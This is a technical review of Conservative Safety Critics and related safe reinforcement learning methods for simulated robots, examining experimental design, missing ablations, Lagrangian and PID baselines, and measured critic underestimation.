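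### What a known safe policy buys

Every zero-violation result in the table requires a known safe policy. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains why an assumption of this kind is necessary. An agent that knows neither the costs nor the transitions must try an action at least once to learn that it is unsafe. Li and colleagues add that the existence of a safe policy does not help an agent that doesn't know which policy is safe.

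An agent with a known safe policy can follow it until it has enough data to justify doing anything else. If that policy's risk is below the limit, the agent can also use the difference to explore. Suppose a robot never falls when it stands still, and its average risk of falling per episode must not exceed 0.05. It can then try a completely unknown gait in 5% of episodes, because its average risk would stay within the limit even if every attempt ended in a fall. If the safe policy's risk were already 0.05, there would be no room for such attempts.

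The best policy's distance from the limit matters as well. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) studies repeated single choices with a safety limit. When the best choice lies exactly at the limit, the agent may need a long time to confirm that it is safe, and the bound on regret grows to order T^(2/3).

For some tasks a safe policy is easy to supply. Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based controller for a self-driving car that follows strict speed limits and prioritizes avoiding collisions. Standing still is a natural choice for a walking robot, though it yields no data about walking.

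Bharadhwaj and colleagues avoid this requirement because they want a method that needs only a binary failure signal. They list a default safe controller among the assumptions that limit earlier work. In their quadruped task, every method starts from a controller trained to keep the robot standing, but CSC has no rule for returning to that controller when the critic rejects every proposed action.

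Adding such a rule would make CSC's early training safer, but it would not be enough to make CSC allow a safe action it had wrongly rejected. The tabular algorithms correct such mistakes with a margin that shrinks as data accumulate and a reward bonus that leads the agent to collect those data. CSC has no such bonus, and its penalty depends on how the policy differs from the data in the buffer, so more data alone need not reduce the penalty.

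## The original experiments on simulated robots

The published proofs do not guarantee a limit on failures at the settings CSC actually uses, so the algorithm has to be judged by its performance. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared it with four other methods on five simulated robot tasks, with episodes of 500 steps. They ran each method with four random seeds, which affect things like a network's starting weights and the actions it samples. Besides the task reward, the agent received only a binary signal of whether it had failed.

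### The five tasks

| Task | What the agent controls | Goal | Catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point navigation | A point that can turn and move forwards or backwards | Reach a target while avoiding traps | Spending 25 steps in traps |
| Car navigation | A car with two powered front wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel | Reach a target while avoiding traps | Spending 25 steps in traps |
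| Pushing without toppling | A Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints | Push an upright block across a table to a target | The block topples |
| Pushing within a boundary | The same arm | Push a block across a table to a target | The block's centre leaves a rectangle |
| Walking | A Laikago, a four-legged robot | Walk as fast as possible | The robot falls |

The tasks differ in how long a mistake takes to cause a failure. The toppling block is 10 cm tall on a base 5 cm square, so one push near the top can tip it over. In the navigation tasks, the car starts with a health counter of 25, which drops by 1 for each step in a trap. A car that crosses a trap in ten steps survives, so the buffer records no failure. The critic cannot learn that traps are dangerous until a car has spent 25 steps in them, and Bellman updates then have to propagate the risk back to the first of those steps.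 If the car's observations omit the counter, the critic also cannot distinguish a car that has just entered a trap from one that is a step from failure.

In the walking task, starting every method from the standing controller keeps the comparison fair, but the failure counts leave out any falls the robot would have had while learning to stand.

### The four other methods

The simplest comparison was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which maximises reward alone and limits each policy update in the same way as CSC. Bharadhwaj and colleagues chose it over another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, because TRPO learned slightly faster and failed slightly less often in the point navigation task.

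A second version of TRPO subtracted 10 from the reward at each failure. This is a Lagrangian penalty with the multiplier λ fixed at 10, and its strength depends on the scale of the rewards. If a robot earns 1 per step and falls with 250 steps left, it loses 250 in future reward, so a further 10 makes little difference. If it earned 0.01 per step, it would lose only 2.5, and the penalty would matter much more. With only one penalty tested, the results do not show how well a tuned one would have worked.

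The third method was CPO, which limits the predicted cost of each policy update but lets the robot carry out every action the policy selects.

The fourth, Q-ensembles, is the closest to CSC. It is based on Leave No Trace, a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues that trains a second policy to reset the robot when it is in danger. Leave No Trace also trains several critics, whose disagreement indicates how uncertain their estimates are. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted these into an ensemble of 20 safety critics and kept all shared settings the same as in CSC.

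An ensemble can also be made pessimistic by using its highest estimate. If its 20 estimates of a lunge's risk range from 0.02 to 0.40, the designer would use 0.40 and treat the lunge as very risky. As the robot gathers data on lunges, the estimates should converge towards the true risk and the extra caution should fade. CSC's penalty instead depends on how the policy's actions differ from those in the buffer.

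### Failures and returns

CSC had significantly fewer failures per episode than the other methods, and so fewer cumulative failures. Its return was comparable to or better than theirs, even when compared with unconstrained TRPO. CPO and the ensemble also reached failure rates near zero, but CSC did so much earlier.

Early failures can account for most of the damage in training. Suppose two methods start with a failure rate of 20% and eventually reach 1%, but one takes 200 episodes to improve and the other takes 1,000. After 1,000 episodes, the first will have failed about 48 times and the second about 200 times, although their final policies are equally safe.

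CSC's advantage over the ensemble may come from the period before the first failure. With no recorded costs, all 20 critics learn to output 0 for the recorded actions, and they may also agree on similar actions that are dangerous. CSC's penalty raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy favours and the buffer rarely contains, even if the robot has never failed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not test this explanation.

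The good returns are less surprising given that a failure ends the episode, so avoiding failures gives the agent more time to earn reward. If a robot earns 1 per step in 500-step episodes and falls halfway through 40% of them, its average return is 400, compared with 500 for an equally fast robot that never falls. The results show that CSC's pessimism did not prevent learning in these tasks. They are weaker evidence about tasks like those of Stooke and colleagues, where the episode continues after a robot touches a hazard and a reckless agent can keep collecting reward.

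CSC is also stricter than CPO at the same failure limit χ, because its filter limits an action's whole future risk. Some of its advantage could therefore come from targeting a lower failure rate. A fairer experiment would run each method at several limits and compare returns at equal failure rates. If CPO with a limit of 0.01 matched both the failures and the return of CSC with a limit of 0.03, a designer could get CSC's result by tightening CPO's limit.

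The limit on the failure rate, χ, is uncertain because the caption to the main results gives 0.03, while the caption to the complete results in the appendix gives 0.05. The figures may show different runs, or one caption may be wrong. It is therefore unclear whether a failure rate of 0.04, for example, would satisfy the limit.

### The claim of up to 50% fewer failures

In their introduction, Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that CSC reduces the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% "over prior safe exploration methods". They do not say which earlier method or which task this figure refers to. CPO and the ensemble are the most likely candidates for the method, since plain TRPO has no safety mechanism.

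The paper presents the results as learning curves, without a table of failure rates or returns, so the calculation behind the 50% figure is unclear. The figure could refer to all failures during training or to the failure rate at some stage. A halving could also mean a drop from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, which would have very different consequences for a physical robot.

"Up to" means 50% is the largest reduction, and the largest of several noisy comparisons tends to exaggerate the true effect. Suppose two methods are equally safe, and the number of failures typically varies by 30% from one seed to another. An average over four seeds is then typically off by 15%, and the difference between two such averages by about 21%. Among ten independent comparisons, the largest apparent reduction would be about a third on average.

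Bharadhwaj and colleagues say CSC had fewer failures across the tasks, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall result. Four seeds can also be enough to detect a large difference. If all four CSC runs on a task had fewer failures than all four runs of another method, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 70. Four seeds are less useful for measuring the size of the reduction or for ranking methods with similar results.

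### Stricter and looser limits

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also ran CSC with several values of χ. Stricter limits reduced the average number of failures per episode in every task, but the return improved more slowly. A designer can therefore use χ to trade learning speed for safety, as intended.

This test does not show how much the critic's pessimism contributed, because any working constrained method, including a Lagrangian method with an ordinary critic, should fail less when its limit is stricter. In CSC, χ affects both the filter's threshold and the multiplier λ in the policy update, so the test does not separate their effects either.

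Although failures occurred even at χ = 0, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that failure rates quickly dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes. (At χ = 0 the rate could at best equal the limit, since it cannot be negative.)

For a physical robot, 500 episodes is a long time to exceed the limit. A robot that kept to a limit of 0.03 would be expected to fail 15 times in that period, compared with 100 times at a failure rate of 20%. A simulated robot starts again after each failure, so the experiments do not show whether a real one would last long enough to reach the safer stage.

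Averaging over seeds may also hide violations. If three runs have a failure rate of 0.01 and a fourth has 0.08, the average is 0.0275, which is below a limit of 0.03 even though the fourth run's rate is more than twice that limit. Theorem 1 concerns the failure probability of every updated policy in a run, so an average below the limit is weak evidence for it.

Small differences in failure rates are also hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.03, an estimate from 100 episodes in each of four runs has a standard error of about 0.009, so an observed rate of 0.02 would be compatible with a true rate slightly above the limit.

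### Three levels of pessimism

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for the conservatism weight α and found "nearly same performance" with all three. They don't report failures and return separately for this comparison.

This suggests that designers do not need to tune α carefully. But if overestimating risk prevents failures, one might expect a hundredfold increase in the penalty to reduce failures or slow learning, as stricter values of χ did. It did neither, for several possible reasons.

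One possible explanation is that pessimism matters but the smallest weight, α = 0.05, already provides enough of it. If the divergence D between the policy and the buffer were 0.02 at every step of a very long episode, a fully trained critic with this weight would overestimate the policy's risk by about 0.1. The execution threshold is at most 0.0003 when χ = 0.03, so most actions would already fail the filter's test, and a larger α could not make the filter much stricter.

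The exact size of the estimates may also matter little, because the filter only checks whether each one is above the threshold. Suppose a lunge is riskier than a careful step and rarer in the buffer relative to the policy. The critic then gives the lunge a higher risk estimate at every value of α. If the threshold always lies between the two estimates, the filter always rejects the lunge and accepts the careful step. An accurate critic with no penalty could have the same effect.

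In the policy update, the multiplier λ can offset the critic's overestimates. If the critic doubles every cost advantage and λ settles at half its previous value, the penalty on each action stays the same. CSC adjusts λ based on measured failures, so a more pessimistic critic could lead to a lower λ. With a step size of 0.04, this adjustment would be slow, so it is less likely to explain similar results early in training.

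The penalty may also have had much less effect on the neural network than the table formula predicts. With α = 5, the formula lowers the estimate by 2.5 for an action that the policy takes half as often as it appears in the buffer. An error that large would make almost any dangerous action look safe, so the filter would probably perform badly. The similar results at α = 5 therefore suggest that the critic's estimates never came close to the formula's values. CSC makes only small critic updates before the policy changes again, and the network has to give similar estimates for similar actions.

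A run with α = 0, which removes the penalty, would help to separate these explanations. Failures should rise sharply if a small amount of pessimism is essential. They should change little if an ordinary critic's estimates already fall on the right side of the threshold, or if the penalty barely affects the network. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried three values, all positive, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

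### Labelled data and a graded cost

In another experiment on car navigation, Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 transitions to the replay buffer before training, the equivalent of two full episodes. They labelled each transition as safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. All methods then failed less often, and the improvement was especially large for CSC.

These labels contain more information than the usual failure signal, which appears only after 25 steps in traps. The critic can learn where a trap is from a few labelled examples before the car has ever failed. At α = 0.5, the conservative penalty is unlikely to cancel the effect of these examples. By the table formula, an unsafe action with a target of 1 would keep an estimate of 0.5, far above the execution threshold, even if the policy never took it.

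Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the improvement to conservative training, reasoning that CQL works well with fixed data. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because CPO and TRPO normally learn from fresh episodes and make less use of stored transitions. An ordinary critic trained from a buffer might gain a similar advantage over them. The ensemble is a better comparison because it also uses learned safety critics, but it differs from CSC in how it handles uncertainty.

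The labels also require knowledge that CSC is meant to do without. Bharadhwaj and colleagues left some earlier methods out of their comparison because those methods require knowing in advance where the unsafe states are, and the labelled transitions supply a small amount of the same knowledge. Supplying it may be reasonable if each failure is expensive, but the seeded runs show how CSC performs with more help from its designer.

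Another experiment on car navigation replaced the binary signal with a graded one, so that the car received a penalty whenever it was in a trap. CSC again had significantly fewer failures than the other methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues call this an easier setting because the signal warns the agent of an approaching failure.

The paper argues that CPO, unlike CSC, assumes a continuous cost. If the binary signal were CPO's main difficulty, a graded cost should have removed most of the gap between the two methods. A significant gap remained, so CSC's advantage in this task probably has other causes as well, such as the filter.

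A graded cost would also make the same limit much stricter. If each step in a trap costs 1, a failure requires a total cost of 25. With χ still at 0.03, a policy whose average cost per episode meets the limit could fail in at most 0.12% of episodes (0.03 divided by 25). The expected total cost that the critic estimates could also exceed 1, so capping its output at 1 would no longer make sense.

### The missing comparisons

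Bharadhwaj and colleagues never removed the critic's pessimism or the filter while keeping the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Three further runs would have separated their effects:

| Missing run | What a comparison with CSC would measure |
|---|---|
| α = 0, with the filter | The contribution of deliberate overestimation |
| α = 0.5, without the filter | The contribution of rejecting actions |
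| α = 0, without the filter | The combined contribution of both |

The published comparison does not show how much of CSC's advantage over CPO comes from overestimation. Suppose CPO fails 100 times during training and CSC fails 50 times. If CSC without overestimation (α = 0) failed 55 times, overestimation would account for only 5 of the 50 failures avoided, and an ordinary safety critic with a filter would be nearly as good. If it failed 95 times, overestimation would account for 45 of the 50.

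The ensemble is only a partial substitute for the run with α = 0. It has its own way of handling uncertainty, so comparing it with CSC shows which method worked better, but not whether either improves on a single ordinary critic.

The last run in the table would also have served as a Lagrangian baseline with CSC's trust region. Since CSC updates its own policy with a multiplier, this baseline would have shown how much the new parts add to an existing method. It would have needed separate tuning, because the best step size for λ may change once the filter no longer prevents some of the failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues discuss the improved multiplier of Stooke and colleagues as related work but do not test it. They also cite the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, developed at the same time, but do not compare CSC with it. That critic has a filter but no conservative penalty, so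 the comparison would have helped test whether deliberate pessimism was necessary.

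## Comparisons with Lagrangian methods run by other groups

Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not compare CSC with a standard Lagrangian method. At least three other groups have since run their own versions of CSC, with mixed results.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison can mislead if one method gets more training or better tuning than another. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) contains a clear example, from a simulated racing task. The baseline was PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, a common algorithm that discourages large policy changes. One version ran for 40 update iterations with a starting multiplier of 0.001, and another ran for 10 iterations with a starting multiplier of 0. Their average costs were 10.73 and 108.57. (The versions also used different random seeds, so no single setting explains the gap.)

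That study's new method, which adds signals from a vision-language model, had a catastrophe in 8.0% of test episodes. This is much lower than the baseline's 18.3% with 10 iterations, but higher than its 2.5% with 40 iterations, where the baseline's settings matched those of the new method.

The starting multiplier can matter too. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a study of self-driving vehicles, raising the starting value from 4 to 6 made PPO-Lagrangian follow its planned path less closely without making it significantly safer.

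Final costs also don't show whether a method exceeded the limit earlier in training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with ten seeds per method, measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the cost limit. In a task with a running humanoid, every constrained method met the limit at the end, but all except one had exceeded it earlier. The algorithm P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but had the largest overshoot on seven.

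A physical robot's designer also needs the number of failures, which can be large even without any overshoot.

Returns are comparable only between policies that meet the safety limit, since an agent can often get a higher return by ignoring it. *CRAX* scales returns by the best one on each task, excluding the unconstrained agent's. Otherwise, every constrained method would score close to zero on tasks where staying safe greatly reduces returns.

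### The multiplier inside CSC

CSC also uses a Lagrange multiplier, so any advantage over a Lagrangian method could come from its conservative critic, its action filter or its trust region. Isolating the effect of the critic's pessimism requires a run with an ordinary critic and everything else unchanged.

Bethell and colleagues come closest to that test. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) kept the policy update the same but added the conservative critic and the filter together. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared whole algorithms, so their results do not isolate the effect of each part.

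### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues argue that a conservative critic often inflates or flattens its cost estimates. If every action looks almost equally dangerous, the policy gradient gives the agent little indication of which way to move. They expect the problem to be worst when the multiplier is large.

Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), varies the conservatism weight from one recorded transition to the next. It first scores how uncertain the critic is:

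u(s, a) = gᵀ · ( Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + κI )⁻¹ · g

Here g is the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the network's parameters, the sum covers the transitions in the batch, I is the identity matrix, and κ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score is low if many transitions in the batch affect the same parameters in the same way.

In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, u is about 1/n, where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the batch. USC uses log(1 + u) as the conservatism weight and doubles it if the estimated cost is above the batch average. Before any doubling, the weight is about 0.69 for a pair that occurs once and 0.01 for one that occurs a hundred times, so unlike CSC's penalty, the weight shrinks as data accumulate.

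However, the weight depends on the recorded action, not on the untried ones. If a robot has taken a careful step a hundred times in some stance and never lunged, the table version gives that stance a weight of only 0.01, although the critic has no data on lunging there.

After each critic update, USC also picks the most uncertain transitions. It gives each one an artificial cost target, interpolated from similar states and actions where the critic's estimates are less uncertain, and limits how far the new estimates can move from the old ones. This works if risk changes smoothly. Near the edge of a table, where pushing a block one centimetre further can make it fall, interpolation could make a dangerous push look safe.

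The printed objective may have a misprinted sign. Its penalty adds the log-sum-exp of the estimates for randomly sampled actions and subtracts the estimate for the recorded action. Minimising this lowers the estimated cost of sampled actions and raises that of recorded ones, which is the opposite of what CSC does. Bethell and colleagues have published code that could settle the question.

### What Bethell and colleagues measured

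They tested the critics on six simulated tasks. In the four car tasks, a car reaches goals or presses buttons among hazards. FetchReach uses a robot arm, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a speed limit. The basic agent is DDPG, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. The table gives average reward and then average cost per episode:

| Task and cost limit | DDPG alone | Ordinary safety critic | CSC | USC |
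|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1.0 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2, 5.0 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5.0 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2, 5.0 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach, 5.0 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
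| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues write that conservative critics lowered costs further than ordinary ones but often reduced reward. But in their averages, CSC had a higher cost than the ordinary critic on four of the six tasks, and a higher reward on four. On HalfCheetah, its cost was more than eight times as high.

If these averages are reliable, deliberate pessimism made the agent less safe on most tasks. But the spreads are wide. On CarButton2, the ordinary critic's cost was 4.04 ± 4.46 and CSC's was 6.49 ± 3.19. The three-page paper does not give the number of seeds or describe the CSC baseline in detail, so the baseline may lack the filter. If the baseline's code used the same sign as the printed USC objective, its critic would underestimate the risk of untried actions, which could explain the higher costs.

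Few of the policies met their limits. USC and the ordinary critic each met the limit on two tasks, and CSC on one. No method met it on CarGoal2, CarButton1 or HalfCheetah. On CarButton2, the ordinary critic had by far the lowest reward but was the only method within the limit. USC's clearest win was on FetchReach, where all three critics met the limit and USC had the highest reward.

The paper's headline figure of about 40% fewer safety violations also depends on which method USC is compared with. In the text's example, CarButton1, USC's cost was 37% lower than that of DDPG, which has no safety critic, but 8% higher than CSC's.

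Bethell and colleagues also tested USC without the step that creates artificial targets. Without it, USC's cost was higher on all six tasks and exceeded CSC's on the four car tasks. Much of USC's advantage in safety therefore seems to come from the artificial targets rather than from varying the pessimism.

Their claim about gradients has more direct support. On CarGoal2, they compared each critic's map of estimated costs with the true hazards. The mean squared error in the map's gradient was 1.95 for CSC, 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 0.10 for USC. But CSC had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04, against 0.09 for the ordinary critic and 0.08 for USC. The same critic could therefore help a filter, which depends mainly on accurate contrast, and harm a policy update, which depends on an accurate gradient.

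### Adding a filter to a Lagrangian method

Wagener and colleagues used CSC as a baseline for their method, SAILR. Their Lagrangian baseline was primal-dual optimisation (PDO), implemented as PPO with the classic multiplier update. They built CSC by adding a conservative critic to PDO and using it to filter actions. This version lacks the original's trust region, but it differs from PDO only in the critic and the filtering.

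They used two simulated tasks. In the first, a point robot earned reward for following a circle at speed but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In the second, a half-cheetah had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. They ran ten seeds on the first task and eight on the second, with a failure limit of 0.01. They adjusted the settings by hand until all the algorithms performed well, and used a multiplier step size of 0.05 for all the constrained methods.

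SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than CSC, PDO or CPO. On the point robot, it also had better returns and safety after training. Wagener and colleagues plot CSC and PDO as separate curves but do not discuss which was safer.

In their main point-robot runs, Wagener and colleagues used a cost that rose as the robot approached the boundary. When they repeated the experiment with the original binary cost, CSC and the other baselines earned high returns but violated the constraint many times during training. That is a poor result for CSC, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed for binary signals. SAILR also struggled, and only its version with an exact model of the robot was both safe during training and successful afterwards.

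Unlike CSC, SAILR also starts with a backup policy, which makes the point robot brake. One version learned when to intervene from 10 million examples, generated by trying actions from states across the task and then braking. Training itself lasted about 2 million steps (500 epochs with a batch size of 4,000), so that version's interaction budget was several times larger than CSC's. Other versions replaced these examples with a model of the robot, which CSC also lacked.

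Wagener and colleagues also object to filters like CSC's, which test an action's whole future risk. SAILR intervenes only if an action is riskier than the backup policy's by more than a set margin. Suppose a robot is already off balance, and the risk is 0.50 if it brakes, as the backup policy would, 0.52 if it takes a careful step and 0.90 if it lunges. With a margin of 0.08, which they used in one version, SAILR allows the careful step and blocks the lunge. CSC would reject all three actions, because its threshold is at most 0.0003 for a limit of 0.03.

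Wagener and colleagues also bound the return that SAILR can lose by overriding actions. The bound is 2/(1 − γ) times the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, plus any error in learning. If that probability is 1% and γ = 0.99, the loss could be as much as 2 out of a maximum return of 100, apart from learning error.

In one half-cheetah experiment by Wagener and colleagues, a simple intervention rule prevented every violation during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without it. Published failure counts for CSC also come from episodes run with its filter on, so researchers should test the final policy both with and without the filter.

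### CSC on accumulating costs

Mani and colleagues ran CSC for 2 million steps on two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with a limit of 10 on the total cost per episode. They compared it with CVPO, a constrained algorithm that also learns from a replay buffer but does not use the standard Lagrangian update. CSC kept its costs closer to the limit, while CVPO learned to earn reward much faster.

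They used the settings from the original CSC paper, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues had chosen for binary failures. If they also kept that paper's rule for the execution threshold, the filter would have been very strict. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10, the threshold is at most 0.1. A policy that spreads a cost of 10 evenly over a 1,000-step episode has an expected discounted cost of about 1 for most of the episode, ten times the threshold. This could explain both the low costs and the poor returns, and a looser threshold might have balanced the two better.

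Mani and colleagues classify CSC as a Lagrangian method and raise its starting multiplier to make it safer. On one task with a robot hand and another with a four-legged robot, all the methods they tested had fewer failures at stricter settings but earned less reward.

Excessive caution can also arise without a conservative critic. In the robot-hand task, where dropping the pen counts as a failure, CPO with a limit of 0.01 learned to keep the hand still, even though its critic isn't designed to overestimate risk. Mani and colleagues blame penalties from early failures, which can discourage an agent from exploring before it has learned to do anything useful.

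Their remedy, SRPL, trains a network to predict how many steps away the next unsafe state is, and gives this prediction to the policy as an extra input. Adding it to CSC made learning significantly faster. CSC may therefore learn slowly partly because the policy has too little information about danger, and not only because of the filter.

### PID control as a stronger baseline

The remedy of Stooke and colleagues for oscillating costs is PID control (proportional, integral and derivative), a standard technique in engineering. After each batch of episodes it sets:

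λ = max( 0, K_P · excess + K_I · sum + K_D · rise )

The excess is the current cost minus the limit. The sum is the running total of the excess over all batches so far, and it never drops below zero. The rise is the increase in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell. K_P, K_I and K_D weight the excess, the sum and the rise, respectively. When K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is the classic one.

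In the earlier example, the robot had a limit of 3% and fell in 13%, 8% and then 2% of episodes. With K_I = 10, the classic multiplier went from 1.0 to 1.5 to 1.4. Adding K_P = 10 changed these values to 2.0, 2.0 and 1.3 for the same failure rates. The penalty reaches its highest value after the first batch and falls as soon as the robot is back within the limit.

The derivative term can act even earlier. Suppose the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2% and has never exceeded the 3% limit. The classic multiplier is still 0, but with K_P = 10 and K_D = 100 the new one is 1.4, which slows the rise before the robot reaches the limit.

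Stooke and colleagues explain the damping by treating learning as continuous motion of the policy's parameters x. If g is the excess cost, the parameters obey:

ẍ + ( A + K_P · ∇g ∇gᵀ ) · ẋ + K_I · g · ∇g = 0

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the middle term acts as friction. A depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, and may provide too little friction to keep the policy from overshooting the limit. The proportional term adds friction along the direction in which the cost changes.

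They also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not cause an enormous update. Baselines that omit this step can perform badly for a reason that is easy to fix. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, the growing multiplier directly scaled the gradients of two Lagrangian methods, and their training oscillated violently.

In four Safety Gym environments, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training at every K_I below 0.1. On one of the harder tasks, it also achieved a combination of high returns and low violations that the classic rule did not match at any K_I tested. Each result is an average over four runs.

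Other groups have found less benefit from PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a classic multiplier with TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a car task, PID control lowered the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72 with the same reward, but in the worst 1% of episodes the cost was at least 83, compared with 64 for the classic multiplier. Zhang and colleagues also observed that PID control often fails to beat the plain update.

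Mani and colleagues' results suggest that whether TRPO with PID control is safer than CPO depends on the type of cost. On PointGoal1, TRPO with PID control averaged a cost of about 10.9 per 1,000 steps over all of training, close to the limit of 10, while CPO averaged about 16.1. But PID control earned less than half as much reward, 3.0 against 6.3. In the robot-hand task, where failure is all-or-nothing, the two methods dropped the pen almost equally often, 6,629 and 6,667 times.

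A binary failure signal may be too noisy for the derivative term. If a robot's failure rate stays at 2%, it could easily fall once in one batch of 100 episodes and three times in the next. With K_D = 100, this chance difference would add 2 to the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms to reduce this noise, but smoothing also delays the response.

PID control and a conservative critic are not exclusive alternatives, since a designer could use the PID rule for the multiplier inside CSC.

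### The results side by side

| Study | Tasks and seeds | Closest Lagrangian baseline | Cost or violations with CSC | Return with CSC | Best method and who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethell and colleagues | Six tasks, seeds not stated | Ordinary safety critic | Higher than the baseline on four tasks | Higher than the baseline on four tasks | USC, by the same group |
| Wagener and colleagues | Point robot (10 seeds), half-cheetah (8) | PDO, with the same policy update | Far more violations in training than SAILR | Below SAILR on the point robot | SAILR, by the same group |
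| Mani and colleagues | PointGoal1 and PointButton1, seeds for CSC not stated | TRPO with PID control, in separate runs | Better at meeting the limit than CVPO | Lower than CVPO | CVPO with SRPL added, by the same group (SRPL) and others (CVPO) |

In every study, the best method includes something the group running the comparison had proposed. Researchers usually know their own method better and have more reason to tune it, so these rankings probably favor the new methods. Bethell and colleagues' comparison of CSC with the ordinary critic is less prone to this bias because they invented neither, though they did have a reason to expect CSC to do badly.

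None of the three groups compared CSC with a PID Lagrangian method under the same training conditions. Mani and colleagues ran both, but they tested the PID version in a separate set of experiments, alongside methods that learn only from fresh episodes. These results are therefore not enough to determine whether CSC is safer than a well-tuned Lagrange multiplier.

### Simulated and physical robots

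All three groups tested CSC in simulation, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues had. On a physical robot, wear would gradually change the risk of each action, so old entries in the replay buffer could make the critic's estimates too low.

The closest hardware evidence concerns the Lagrangian baselines, not CSC. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* includes vehicle-in-the-loop experiments, which combine a real vehicle with simulated surroundings. The two Lagrangian policies that had oscillated in training were also unstable in these experiments.

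## Measured errors of safety critics and more selective pessimism

Researchers can check a critic's estimates by running the current policy for many extra episodes and comparing the average cost with the critic's estimate. Failure counts and returns are not enough to tell whether the estimates were right. The check is practical in a simulator, where the extra failures do no damage.

### Comparing estimates with true costs

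Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes to obtain the true costs in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. In both, the critic's estimates were consistently and substantially too low during training. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found severe underestimation in SAC-Lagrangian. This method adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer. They used 100 episodes to obtain the true costs and show results for a navigation task and a one-legged hopping robot.

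The number of episodes limits how small an error these tests can detect. If the discounted cost typically varies by 10 from one episode to the next, an average over 100 episodes is off by about 1, and an average over 1,000 by about 0.3.

Both groups attribute this to the selection effect described earlier, in which the agent favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Slow learning could also contribute, since little in the training data pushes a critic's estimates above 0 until the agent has incurred some costs. On the navigation task, even a deliberately pessimistic critic did not overestimate costs early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the rarity of costs there.

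These measurements cover the actions the current policy takes. They provide little evidence about the rarely tried actions whose estimated risk CSC's penalty is meant to raise. Neither group measured CSC's critic. The closest evidence is Bethell and colleagues' comparison of CSC's cost map with the true hazards in one car task.

Wu and colleagues also explain why errors in estimating cost do more harm than errors in estimating reward. A reward critic with large errors can still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate also has to fall on the right side of the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the true cost is 26, but the critic estimates 24. An algorithm that uses the critic's estimate to set its penalty multiplier will then lower the penalty when it should raise it. CSC and PID control avoid this particular problem because they adjust the multiplier using measured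 costs.

### Adding cost near remembered danger

Gao and colleagues correct the underestimation with a method called MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation). It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, then adds an extra cost to states that resemble them:

c_I = √( sum over the 10 nearest stored states of ξ / (distance² + ξ) )

Here ξ is 0.001. The algorithm compresses the states before measuring distances, which makes the search faster. If all ten stored states match the robot's current state exactly, c_I is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from all ten, c_I is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is about 0.1. The algorithm then normalises these values.

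The extra cost enters the critic's Bellman target with a weight β:

y = cost + β · c_I + γ · (estimate for the next state and action)

After each update, the algorithm changes β according to the critic's bias, which is the estimate minus the true value:

new β = max( 0, γⁿ · ( β − step size · bias / c_I ) )

Suppose β is 1, the step size is 0.1 and c_I is 0.5. The expression in the inner brackets is then 1.4 if the critic underestimates the cost by 2, and 0.6 if it overestimates by 2. Running 1,000 episodes for every update would be far too slow, so MICE estimates the true value from the episodes it has just collected for training.

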